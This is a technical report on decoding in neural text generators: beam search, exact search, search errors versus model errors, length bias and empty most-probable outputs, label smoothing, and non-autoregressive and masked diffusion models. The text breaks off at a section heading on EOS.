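# Search errors and length bias in beam search, and whether non-autoregressive generators avoid them

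## What are beam search, the most probable output and a search error?

Beam search is a method for choosing one output from a model that writes text word by word. Translation systems, summarisers and image captioners have long relied on it. For open-ended text, such as a chatbot's replies, sampling (drawing each word at random according to the model's probabilities) is now more common, as Xiao and Zhu note in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2026). Beam search looks for the output the model gives the highest probability, but often misses it. These misses are useful because the most probable output is often far too short or even empty, so a more thorough search can give worse text.

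### How a model scores an output

Language models read and write tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model generates a sequence one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Given an input x (a German sentence to translate into English, say) and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. Multiplying these one-step probabilities gives the probability of the whole output y. This is the chain rule of probability, and in logarithms the product becomes a sum:

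log P(y | x) = Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, x)

Programs work with the sum because the product soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

Every complete output ends with EOS, the end-of-sequence symbol. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (Neubig, 2017) uses the example "she went home", whose probability is the product of four factors: the probability of "she" at the start, of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of EOS after all three words. Without the EOS factor, the product would be the probability that an output begins with "she went home", rather than the probability that it is exactly this sentence. An ordinary autoregressive model controls length only through the probability it gives EOS at each step. It gives EOS some probability at every step, including the first, so the empty output (EOS alone) is always a candidate.

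The mode is the single output to which the model gives the highest probability. MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding returns the mode or an approximation to it. Checking every candidate is infeasible. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) calculate in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 words or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe.

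Every factor in the product is below 1, so each added token lowers the running score. A long output can still score higher than a short one, because the short output's score includes the probability of EOS at a point where good text would continue, and a good model should make that probability tiny. When it is not tiny enough, scores favour outputs that are too short. This tendency is called length bias.

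### Greedy search and beam search

The simplest decoder is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step until it reaches EOS and never revises a choice. Suppose one token has probability 0.5 but leads to ten equally likely continuations, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to a single continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy search picks the first token, so after the next step its sequence has probability 0.05, when the second token would have given a sequence with probability 0.36. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, describes this as the garden-path problem, in which the decoder commits to an early token that looks best but has only improbable continuations.

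Beam search guards against such mistakes by keeping k partial outputs instead of one, where k is the beam width. Stahlberg and Byrne's version works as follows.

1. Start with a beam that holds only an empty prefix, with a log-probability of 0.
2. Extend every unfinished output in the beam with every token in the vocabulary, EOS included, and add the new token's log-probability to the running total.
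3. Pool these extensions with any finished outputs already in the beam, keep the k with the highest totals, and discard the rest for good.
4. If the top output ends in EOS, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With a beam width of k = 5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a typical round scores 160,000 extensions and keeps five. Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy search. Xiao and Zhu say that widths of 2 to 5 are usual in practice. A wider beam tends to find higher-scoring outputs, but a particular increase in width may not. Stahlberg notes that a beam of 2 can return a lower-scoring output than greedy search if the prefix that pushes the greedy choice out of the beam is later followed by a series of improbable tokens.

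In step 3, a finished output keeps its slot and its score. The unfinished outputs around it lose probability with every token, so it can rise in the ranking without changing. Once a finished output ranks first, nothing still in the beam can overtake it, because scores only fall, and the search can stop. However, a candidate that the beam discarded earlier might have overtaken it.

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) found in *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* that two widely used libraries, Hugging Face Transformers and fairseq, move finished outputs out of the beam into a separate store and refill the beam with unfinished ones. The libraries stop when the store holds k outputs and return the best of them. Kasai and colleagues call this rule "first come, first served". Papers on decoding mostly assume instead that finished outputs stay in the beam. Kasai and colleagues call this version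 "vanilla" and run it until every slot holds a finished output. The choice made little difference in their translation tests but a large one in summarisation. On XSUM, a set of news articles with short summaries, the vanilla version scored 33.1 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, against 34.4 for the library version and 34.3 for plain greedy search. Results from different papers are therefore not always comparable, even at the same beam width.

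### A worked example

Suppose the correct output is "A B C D", and the model gives probability 0.6 to the right token at each of the five steps, including the final EOS. The whole output has probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. At the first step, A has probability 0.6, an unpromising token X has 0.2, and EOS has 0.1. The remaining probability, at this step and later ones, is spread over tokens that are each too improbable to matter. The table shows what the beam holds after each step, omitting those tokens.

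| Step | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (0.60) | A (0.60), X (0.20) | A (0.60), X (0.20), empty output (0.10) |
| 2 | A B (0.36) | A B (0.36) | A B (0.36), empty output (0.10) |
| 3 | A B C (0.22) | A B C (0.22) | A B C (0.22), empty output (0.10) |
| 4 | A B C D (0.13) | A B C D (0.13) | A B C D (0.13), empty output (0.10) |
| 5 | A B C D EOS (0.078) | A B C D EOS (0.078) | empty output (0.10), A B C D EOS (0.078) |
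| Returned | A B C D | A B C D | nothing |

At widths 1 and 2, beam search drops the empty output immediately. At width 2, X takes its place, although no continuation of X ends up winning. The comparison is uneven because the empty output's 0.10 is a final score, while X's 0.20 will shrink with every added token. At width 3, the beam keeps both. The empty output stays at 0.10 (log probability −2.30), while the full sentence falls to 0.078 (−2.55) with its last token, so the empty output wins.

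The library rule gives the same results. At width 3 it stores the empty output, and no output finished later beats it. At widths 1 and 2 it fills the beam before it reaches EOS in the ranking. The outcome depends on the sentence's length. If the sentence were one token shorter, with the same 0.6 at each step, its probability would be 0.13 and it would win at every width.

### Search errors and model errors

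A decoder makes a search error when it fails to return the output the model scores highest. In the example, beam search makes a search error at widths 1 and 2 but not at width 3. Yet it returns the correct sentence at widths 1 and 2 and an empty output at width 3, because the model scores the empty output above the correct sentence. Scoring a worse output above a better one is a model error. This model error is present at every width, but at widths 1 and 2 the search error keeps it from affecting the output.

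Widening the beam can also lower quality across a whole test set. Search errors become rarer, so beam search more often returns bad outputs to which the model assigns a higher probability than better ones. This is called wide-beam degradation, or the beam search curse.

Researchers count search errors in different ways. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021), a study of models that solve mathematical problems, compares the probability of a correct solution with that of the output the decoder returned. It attributes a failure to the search if the correct solution is much more probable, and to the model if the returned output is much more probable. This test needs only two scores and shows whether a perfect search would have fixed the failure, but it misses many search errors. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) counts a search error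 only when the true transcript scores higher than the decoder's choice, and acknowledges that this count is incomplete because the highest available probability is never known. In the worked example, this method would report no search error at width 2, because the decoder returned the correct sentence.

From here on, this report uses the stricter definition, which requires knowing the mode. Finding the mode takes an exact search, which is far slower than beam search. Using exact search, Stahlberg and Byrne found that beam search missed the mode for more than half of their test sentences.

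Papers on this subject often report the length ratio and BLEU. The length ratio is the length of the generated outputs divided by the length of the reference outputs, which are usually human translations. It is 1 when the lengths match overall and near 0 when the system returns almost nothing. BLEU, the traditional score for translation, measures how many of the output's runs of one to four tokens also occur in the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. A short output could score well by containing only words likely to be in the reference, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, exp(1 − 1/r), whenever the length ratio r is below 1. At a ratio of 0.5 the penalty is 0.37, so even an output that matches the reference perfectly as far as it goes loses almost two thirds of its score. BLEU counts only exact matches, whereas COMET, which Kasai and colleagues used for translation, is one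 of a newer group of metrics that compare texts using a neural network's representations and agree better with human judges.

### Training on true text

Exposure bias is another possible cause of bad output, besides bad search and bad scores. In training, the correct output is already known, so the model can learn to predict each token from the true preceding tokens rather than its own. This is called teacher forcing. It also makes training fast because no prediction has to wait for an earlier one, so some architectures can compute them all at once, as Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017) explain in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*. In use, the model has no true text to continue from. It continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes, and may encounter situations that training never covered. Exposure bias is the harm that results from this mismatch between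 training and use.

Length bias and exposure bias both concern faults in generation, but length bias can occur without exposure bias. In the worked example, the model gives the empty output a probability of 0.10 before writing any tokens, and all five factors of the full sentence depend only on correct earlier tokens. The empty output is still more probable, even though the calculation never has the model continue from its own mistakes. Exposure bias may cause other failures.

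### Generators that do not write left to right

A non-autoregressive model predicts many or all tokens of the output in parallel, in one pass or a few. Gu and colleagues built the first such model for neural translation. In its plainest form a one-pass model first chooses a length T and then predicts the token at each of the T positions independently of the others:

P(y | x) = P(T | x) × P(y₁ | x) × … × P(y_T | x)

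Once the length is fixed, a non-autoregressive model's most probable output is the top token at each position, as *Sequence-Level Training for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2021) explains. Finding it takes no beam search, so a promising prefix can't lead the search to a worse output, and EOS doesn't compete with the words. But the output can be incoherent. "Thank you" can become "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German, and a model that picks each word without seeing the others cannot allow both without also allowing "Danke Dank". Gu and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model first predict how many target words each source word should produce, with the total serving as the length. *Mask-Predict*, by Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019), uses several passes instead of one. Its model predicts all the words, then masks those with the lowest probability and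 predicts them again, for a fixed number of rounds. It came within about 1 BLEU point of a standard left-to-right model.

Masked diffusion language models apply the same idea to general text. They start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a much-studied example, LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. In training, a random share of the tokens, from none to all, is masked, and the model learns to restore them from the remaining tokens on both sides. To generate an answer, the user first fixes its number of masked positions, known as the canvas. At each step, the model proposes a token for every masked position, and the decoder keeps the proposals with the highest probability and masks the rest again. With a canvas of 512 positions and 256 steps, two tokens become final at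 each step, possibly far apart. In this basic procedure, the decoder never changes a token it has kept. Some newer systems can revise their tokens. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma Diffusion starts with random tokens instead of masks and can change any of them at a later step.

In practice, most systems restrict this order. They divide the text into blocks, finish the blocks from left to right, and choose positions by confidence only within the current block. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 tokens for Nvidia's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for Gemma Diffusion. Blocks allow variable-length output and save computation. They also help the confidence rule work. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the rule works badly when the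 block is too large.

Nie and colleagues padded short training answers with EOS and treated the padding as ordinary text, so LLaDA signals a short answer by filling the unused end of the canvas with EOS. But this means the model can predict EOS at any position and at any step, including near the front, where there should be words. Some decoders make a misplaced EOS more damaging. The speech recogniser in *Decoding Strategies for Diffusion-Based ASR* (2026) has a canvas of 128 positions, and once it commits to one EOS, it sets every unfilled position to EOS. EOS overflow is the failure in which a model fills most of its canvas with EOS and answers too briefly.

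Showing that a decoder missed the most probable output is much harder for a masked diffusion model than for beam search. An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of any finished text in one calculation. For a masked diffusion model, that calculation is generally intractable because the model can fill in the same text in a vast number of orders, so researchers use a lower bound on the probability instead.

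Even so, these models can help explain why an autoregressive system returns a blank or a fragment. The cause may be the search, the model's scores, or left-to-right generation, in which EOS competes with words from the first step and no token can be taken back. One-pass translation models remove both the left-to-right order and EOS, while masked diffusion models loosen the order but keep EOS. If a failure persists in either kind of model, left-to-right generation alone cannot be the cause. If it disappears, it is still unclear which change removed it.

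## How often does beam search miss the most probable output?

By 2017, researchers knew that a wider beam could make neural translations worse. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, listed this among the field's main problems, along with rare words and long sentences. This was surprising because a wider beam had usually improved both the model's score and the translation in older statistical systems. Koehn and Knowles varied the beam width of neural systems from the University of Edinburgh for eight language pairs. For almost every pair, quality peaked at some width and then fell, mainly because the translations became shorter. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. The effect is commonly called the "beam search curse", after *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018).

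Stahlberg gives an example in which the English source mentions a woman's husband, a former Tory councillor. Greedy search produces "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat der Tory." After "Stadtrat" (councillor), the word "der" is more probable than a full stop, so greedy search continues. A wide beam also keeps the version that stops at "Stadtrat". That version leaves out the Tory Party, but its total score is higher, so beam search returns it.

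Comparing beam widths can reveal search errors, since a wider beam sometimes finds an output with a higher score. But it can't show how many errors remain with the widest beam tested.

### How exact search works

Stahlberg and Byrne made it possible to count exactly how often beam search misses the most probable output. An output's score can only fall as it grows, so if a partial output already scores below some finished output, none of its continuations can be the most probable output, and the search can skip them all.

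1. Run ordinary beam search and take the score of its output as the bound to beat.
2. Start again from the empty prefix and explore depth-first, which means following one branch as far as it will go before trying the next. At each prefix, try EOS before any other token.
3. Drop any prefix whose score is below the bound.
4. On reaching a finished output that beats the bound, raise the bound to its score.
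5. When no branches remain, return the output that set the bound. It is the mode.

In the earlier worked example, beam search at width 2 returns "A B C D" with probability 0.078, so exact search starts with 0.078 as its bound. It tries EOS first, which gives the empty output with probability 0.10 and raises the bound to 0.10. The prefixes A, A B, A B C and A B C D all stay above 0.10, but the final EOS lowers the probability to 0.078, so the search rejects the sentence. The prefix X has probability 0.20, but none of its next tokens has a probability of 0.5 or more, so every continuation falls below 0.10. The empty output is therefore the mode.

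Unlike beam search, exact search discards only partial outputs that cannot be extended into the most probable output. Its running time is unpredictable, so it is suited to analysis rather than everyday translation.

### What exact search found

Stahlberg and Byrne translated all 2,169 sentences of a standard English-German news test set. Their main model was the smaller "base" version of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

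| Decoder | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 made the search take ten times as long but hardly reduced the errors. Beam search still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne also report a length ratio of 0.06 for exact search, which is inconsistent with the BLEU score of 2.1. At that ratio, the brevity penalty would reduce even a perfect match to practically zero, and a BLEU of 2.1 requires a ratio above 0.2.

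The table also shows that most of beam search's errors at width 10 are on sentences whose mode is empty. Neither greedy search nor width 10 ever returned an empty output, so both miss the mode for every such sentence. These sentences account for 51.8 points of the 57.7% search error rate at width 10. The other 5.9 points come from sentences whose mode contains words. Width 10 misses the mode for about 12% of those sentences, and greedy search misses it for about 45%. A beam of 10 is therefore fairly good at finding the mode when the mode isn't empty.

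Three other systems, which Stahlberg and colleagues had built for a 2018 translation competition, had the same problem.

| Model | Empty modes | Search errors at width 10 | BLEU at width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |
| SliceNet (a convolutional network) | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |

With the big Transformer, the most probable output was empty for a quarter of sentences, half the base model's rate. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the team also trained the competition systems differently from the base model.

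How often the mode is empty depends on training. Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, ran their own exact search on another English-German test set and found that the mode was empty for 64.7% of the sentences. The share fell to 34.9% when they trained without label smoothing, a technique that reserves a little probability for every token in the vocabulary. It fell to 0.9% when they added a model's translations of the source sentences to the training data. BLEU under beam search stayed between 26.8 and 28.1, so a user would have seen almost no difference between these systems.

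Yan and colleagues also extended exact search to the ten most probable outputs, to check whether good translations ranked just below an empty one. On Chinese-English, they scored these ten and the ten from beam search with a version of COMET that gives more weight to the top of each list, where 0 stands for an average translation and 100 for a strong one. The most probable outputs scored −75 and the beam search outputs scored 19. So the poor quality extends beyond the single most probable output, and beam search avoids much of it by missing those outputs.

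In Stahlberg and Byrne's main experiment, longer source sentences also had more search errors and more empty modes. When the source was longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty.

### Exact search with the length under control

To prevent empty translations, Stahlberg and Byrne first required each translation to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This made exact search much slower, because the empty output's high score had often let the search rule out most branches early. They stopped searching on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor, which left 73.0% of the test set. Many of the translations found were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source sentence. The model's scores favoured short outputs in general, with the empty output as the extreme case.

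Stahlberg and Byrne ran further experiments on the 48.3% of sentences for which every search finished in time. These sentences were easier. Beam search at width 10 scored 37.0 BLEU on them, compared with 30.3 on the full set, and even unconstrained exact search scored 27.2. Exact search also scored 37.0 when restricted to outputs of the same length as the beam's, so any more probable outputs of that length that beam search missed made no difference to BLEU. When the length was set to that of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9. The reference length isn't available in practice, but the gain shows that the model could rank translations usefully when they were all the same length.

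They also tested length normalisation, a common remedy that divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. A normalised score can rise as an output grows, so the original rule for dropping branches no longer works. Stahlberg and Byrne instead set a separate bound for each possible length. If beam search returns an output of length L with log-probability s, the starting bound for length k is

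γₖ = (k + 1) × s / (L + 1)

where the added 1s prevent division by zero. An output of length k has to beat γₖ to have a better score per token than the beam's output. The search finds the best output at each length, up to 1.2 times the length of the source, and then compares them by normalised score.

This brought the length ratio to 1.03 and BLEU to 36.4, up from 27.2 without normalisation but still below the 37.0 of plain beam search at width 10. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that normalisation corrects the length without fixing the underlying model. With normalisation, beam search scored 36.3 at both width 10 and width 30, almost the same as exact search, so better search no longer lowered BLEU on these sentences but barely raised it.

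### Why the same search works for grammar correction

Translation might be an unusually hard case because most sentences have many good translations. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared it with grammatical error correction, where a faulty sentence usually has few sensible corrections. They used the same Transformer architecture for both tasks and trained without label smoothing.

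To measure how much choice a sentence allows, they used test sets with several human answers per sentence. Their uncertainty measure, u, is the average edit distance between two answers divided by the average length of an answer:

u = (average edit distance over all pairs of answers) / (average answer length)

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. If two translations of ten words each are five word edits apart, u is 0.5. If all the answers are identical, u is 0. Translation had a higher average u than correction at every sentence length, and in both tasks u rose with length.

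In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, while in correction, quality levelled off at a width of about 10. Search errors, measured against exact search, explained the difference. Even at width 500, beam search missed the mode for more than 20% of the sentences in each of the four translation directions, most often from English to German. In correction, it made no search errors at any width above 10.

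Exact search also took far less computation for correction than for translation. Stahlberg and colleagues counted how many prefixes the model had to process before the search was guaranteed to have found the most probable output. Processing 1,000 prefixes was enough for nearly all the correction sentences but only about half of the translation sentences. Some translations needed around 100,000, and some from Lithuanian to English needed more.

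This difference arises because translation models spread their probability over many more outputs than correction models do. In correction, the most probable output held 40% of the probability on average. On one correction test set, the ten outputs from a beam of 10 together held more than half of the probability for about three quarters of the sentences. In translation, even 1,000 outputs together reached half for only a tiny fraction of the sentences.

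This concentration makes search easy. If the mode has probability p, each of its prefixes has a probability of at least p. The candidates at any one step are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and no more than 1/p of them can reach p. A beam at least 1/p wide therefore cannot lose the mode, provided that finished outputs stay in the beam and the search stops only when one of them ranks first. If the mode has probability 0.4, for example, a width of 3 is always enough. The same limit applies to exact search, where at most two prefixes of any given length can survive once the bound reaches 0.4.

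The calculation also implies that if a beam of width 100 misses the mode, the mode must have a probability below 1%. Stahlberg and Byrne used the stopping rule that the calculation requires, and they found that width 100 missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. For each of these sentences, even the most probable translation therefore had a probability below 1%.

In translation, beam search often missed the most probable output, but the outputs it found usually had nearly as much total probability as the most probable ones. Stahlberg and colleagues compared the 100 most probable outputs with the 100 that beam search found. The total probability of the two lists differed by less than 0.001 in every setting except Finnish to English.

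The evidence that uncertainty causes the search errors is weaker within a task than between tasks. Across individual sentences, u had a rank correlation of only 0.18 to 0.24 with errors by greedy search, where 1 would be perfect. It correlated more strongly with the total probability of the top 100 outputs, at −0.51 and −0.53 on two of the three test sets and −0.23 on the third. Correction also differs from translation in that most of a corrected sentence is copied from the input, so the input largely determines where the output should end. Comparing the two tasks cannot separate the effect of this advantage from that of lower uncertainty.

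### Newer models

These counts describe translation and correction systems from 2018 to 2022, most of them small by current standards. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) applied exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters and still found cases where the most probable output was empty. The evidence for models from 2025 and 2026 is less direct because it comes from comparing decoders, which can prove that search errors occur but can't give a full count.

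Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested NLLB-200, a translation model from 2022, and Tower+, a language model from 2025 adapted for translation. With NLLB-200, beam search at width 7 produced outputs with a higher average probability than greedy search in all 364 language pairs, so greedy search missed more probable translations. For Tower+, widening the beam raised the probability most in languages that its developers had not trained it to translate. More probable translations were not always better. When NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, width 7 improved quality for about half of them. The widest beam tested was 7, so the results don't show whether a beam of 100 would still reduce quality.

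*Salute the Classic* (2024), which revisits Koehn and Knowles's six challenges with Llama 2, suggests that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models. In German-to-English translation, a beam of 5 scored 41.6 BLEU, against 39.2 for sampling that strongly favoured probable tokens. The gap on COMET was much smaller, 83.9 against 83.5. These scores show that a modest beam is safe for such a model, but they don't show what its most probable output looks like. The same was true of the good results at width 10 for the systems of 2019.

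Outside translation, *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) studied Qwen and Olmo language models on mathematics, coding, medical questions and other tasks. Within a set of questions, more probable answers were often more likely to be correct. But changing the decoder or its settings to obtain more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy. The beam searches used length normalisation and widths of only 1 to 3, so the result is more about the value of probable answers than the danger of short ones.

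Short factual answers are probably the easiest case for search in current models, as the calculation above predicts. In the question-answering tests of *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025), about 30 to 50% of randomly sampled answers were duplicates when answers were two to four tokens long, compared with about 17% when they were eight tokens or longer. Frequent duplicates mean that a few outputs hold much of the probability, which a narrow beam can find.

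## Why do models give short outputs such high probability?

In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed any empty sentences from their English-German training data, but with a beam of 512, their models still returned empty translations for about half of the test sentences. Training raises the probability of the true translations, which are never empty, at the expense of all other outputs, so the empty output should end up with almost no probability.

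*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports that a Chinese-English model gave the empty output an average probability of about 1 in 10,000, so sampling from the model would rarely produce an empty translation. Yet the empty output was the mode for 57.7% of the test sentences, because every full translation of those sentences was even less probable. Empty modes are most common for long sentences because a full translation loses probability as it gets longer, while the empty output's probability hardly changed between short and long source sentences.

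General-purpose language models give the empty output similar probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues measured an average of about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA-7B and 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco, a version tuned to follow instructions. In one of their story-completion examples, stopping at once was more probable than the best ten-token ending, "Sarah was very happy with her new telescope" (log-probabilities of −7.79 and −8.77).

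The empty output can be the most probable because the model gives it too much probability or because it gives good outputs too little. Researchers have proposed causes for both.

### Label bias and the fixed budget

Autoregressive models are locally normalised, which means that at each step the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so the probabilities of all the ways to finish a given prefix also add up to 1. If the model gives a prefix too much probability, later steps can divide that probability among the continuations but cannot reduce the total. This problem is called label bias.

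*Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (Murray and Chiang, 2018) illustrates this with a toy model that translates the French "un hélicoptère" one word at a time. The model chooses its first English word based only on "un", which could be translated as either "a" or "an". Suppose it gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and "an" 0.4. "Helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird" can all follow "a", and if they are equally likely, each phrase has a probability of 0.2. Only "autogyro" can follow "an", so "an autogyro" has a probability of 0.4 and is the most probable output. Greedy search would avoid this mistake because it would choose "a" as the first word.

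EOS has the same advantage as "an". A finished output keeps all its probability because it has no continuations to divide it among. In Murray and Chiang's example, the correct translation begins "The British women won Olympic gold", and the empty output has a log-probability of −10.1. The correct translation can win only if its total log-probability stays above −10.1, and it has already fallen below that by the third step. EOS ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens, so an ordinary beam would drop it immediately. When Murray and Chiang widened the beam of a Russian-English system to 1,000, the system returned an empty output for 37.3% of the test sentences.

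The helicopter example depends on the model choosing an article before it has seen the noun, but a real translation model reads the whole source sentence first. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, argue that the standard proof of label bias therefore doesn't apply to such models. The chain rule can represent any distribution over outputs, so with unlimited data and capacity the model would give short outputs the right probabilities. Local normalisation makes length bias possible, but the errors in the probabilities must have another cause.

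Results from word inflection support this view. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that write the required form of a word letter by letter, such as the German genitive plural "Brüder" from "Bruder". Although these models are also locally normalised, exact search with their Transformer never returned an empty output across 90 languages. The empty output had an average log-probability of −6.56, or about 1 in 700, which is higher than in the translation models above. But the best inflection was much more probable, with an average of −0.617, or about 0.54.

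Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, removed local normalisation from translation models. Most models use softmax to turn their raw scores for the next token into probabilities that add up to 1. Stahlberg and Kumar instead gave each token a separate yes-or-no probability of being a valid next token, so two equally good tokens could both score close to 1. Their training loss has one term that raises the score of the true next token and a second that lowers the scores of all others. When the two terms had equal weight, exact search still produced translations that were too short, much as it did with softmax. When they reduced the second term's weight to 0.2, exact search scored 39.1 BLEU from German to English, compared with 23.7 for softmax. Removing normalisation was therefore not enough without also reducing the penalty on tokens that the reference translation did not use.

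### Why training leaves the gap too small

Sountsov and Sarawagi trace the wrong probabilities to the training loss. Suppose that a correct output y⁺ has n tokens and that the competing wrong output y⁻ is a single token, EOS. The difference between their log-probabilities, called the margin, has two parts:

log P(y⁺) − log P(y⁻) = m_L + m_R

m_L = log P(y₁⁺) − log P(y₁⁻)

m_R = log P(y₂⁺ | y₁⁺) + … + log P(yₙ⁺ | y₁⁺, …, yₙ₋₁⁺)

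The local margin, m_L, compares the two outputs at the first step. The other part, m_R, is the log-probability of the rest of the correct output, which is negative and becomes more so with length. In the worked example from the first section, where A has probability 0.6 and EOS 0.1, m_L is log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79. The remaining four tokens give m_R = 4 × log 0.6 = −2.04. The total margin is −0.25, so the empty output is more probable even though the right token is six times as probable as EOS at the first step.

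If only two first tokens are possible, training minimises

log(1 + e^(−m_L)) − m_R

The probability of EOS at the first step affects only the first term, which is already close to zero once m_L is moderately large. This explains much of the puzzle. If EOS has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the first step, reducing that to zero would improve the log-probability of a training sentence by only about 0.0001. A sentence of 20 words might have a log-probability of −8, so better predictions of later tokens could improve it much more. The loss compares tokens one step at a time and never directly compares the full translation with the empty one.

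Sountsov and Sarawagi tested the argument on artificial sequences. The most probable long sequence had a true probability of 0.54, regardless of its length, and the one-token sequence had a true probability of 0.40. An autoregressive model with unconstrained parameters learned the correct margin. Sountsov and Sarawagi then added regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that helps prevent overfitting. As the penalty grew, the margin shrank and eventually turned negative, although the local margin stayed positive. With a fixed penalty, the model ranked the one-token sequence first whenever the long sequence had more than two tokens.

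The same pattern appeared in models that choose replies to Reddit comments and film dialogue. In 27% of the Reddit errors, the correct reply had the more probable token where the two replies diverged, but the wrong reply still scored higher overall. The figure was 21% for film dialogue and about half among longer Reddit replies. In the other errors, the model already favoured the wrong token there, so the margin argument explains only some of the errors.

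### Label smoothing

To discourage overconfidence, label smoothing reserves a little probability for every token, and this makes good translations less probable. Let q be a token's correct probability, V the size of the vocabulary and α the share that smoothing spreads evenly over it, usually 0.1. A model that minimises the smoothed loss perfectly gives the token a probability of

p = (1 − α)q + α/V

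Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, worked out what this does to a whole output. The tokens that beam search keeps usually have probabilities far above α/V, so the second term hardly matters for them. For an output of T tokens, this leaves

log P(y) ≈ log q(y₁) + … + log q(y_T) + T log(1 − α)

Label smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers each token's log-probability by about 0.105, because log 0.9 ≈ −0.105. Over 20 tokens, this multiplies the output's probability by about 0.12.

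Smoothing also sets a minimum probability for EOS. A perfectly trained model gives every token a probability of at least α/V at every step. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the empty output therefore has a probability of at least 0.1/32,000, or about 3.1 in a million. No token can have a probability above 1 − α + α/V, which is just over 0.9, so an output of T tokens has a probability of at most about 0.9^T. From 121 tokens on, this maximum is below 3.1 in a million, so the empty output is more probable than any output that long, whatever the length of the source sentence. Most tokens in real translations have probabilities well below 0.9, so real translations become less probable than the empty output at much shorter lengths.

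Shi and colleagues measured a penalty close to the predicted one. They trained models with and without smoothing in both directions between German and English and between Japanese and Chinese. In all four cases, smoothing lowered the average log-probability per token of the reference translation by 0.10 or 0.11. It made the empty output slightly less probable for German and English but more probable for Japanese and Chinese. Their German-English figures show how a 20-word translation can become less probable than the empty output.

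| Training | 20-word translation | Empty output | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without smoothing | 20 × −0.40 = −8.0 | −8.94 | Translation |
| With smoothing | 20 × −0.51 = −10.2 | −9.41 | Empty output |

At these averages, the empty output becomes more probable than translations longer than about 22 tokens without smoothing and about 18 tokens with it. With the beam of 512, the German-English model returned an empty output for 52.5% of the sentences with smoothing and still did so for 43% without it.

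Liang and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect after training. They subtracted a small constant δ from every token's probability, replaced any negative results with zero, and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. Setting δ to α/V, which is 0.1/V here, should undo the smoothing. The table gives BLEU at beam widths of 4 and 200 for translation from English.

| Target language | Trained without smoothing | Trained with smoothing | Smoothing undone (δ = 0.1/V) | Stronger correction (δ = 100/V) |
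|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 24.2 → 23.4 | 24.5 → 23.4 | 24.6 → 23.6 | 24.3 → 24.1 |
| German | 40.3 → 38.2 | 40.0 → 37.2 | 40.0 → 38.0 | 40.2 → 39.3 |
| French | 38.9 → 35.5 | 39.1 → 35.6 | 39.1 → 36.5 | 39.2 → 36.6 |
| Chinese | 28.6 → 24.8 | 29.5 → 23.7 | 29.5 → 24.0 | 29.4 → 26.5 |

Most of the loss from a wide beam occurs even without smoothing. For German, the score drops by 2.1 points without smoothing and 2.8 with it, and for French the drop is almost the same either way. The strongest correction, δ = 100/V, helps most, but it goes far beyond undoing the smoothing because it sets any token probability below about 0.3% to zero. An immediate EOS with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is well below that threshold, so much of the gain probably comes from ruling out very early endings.

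### One EOS for every length

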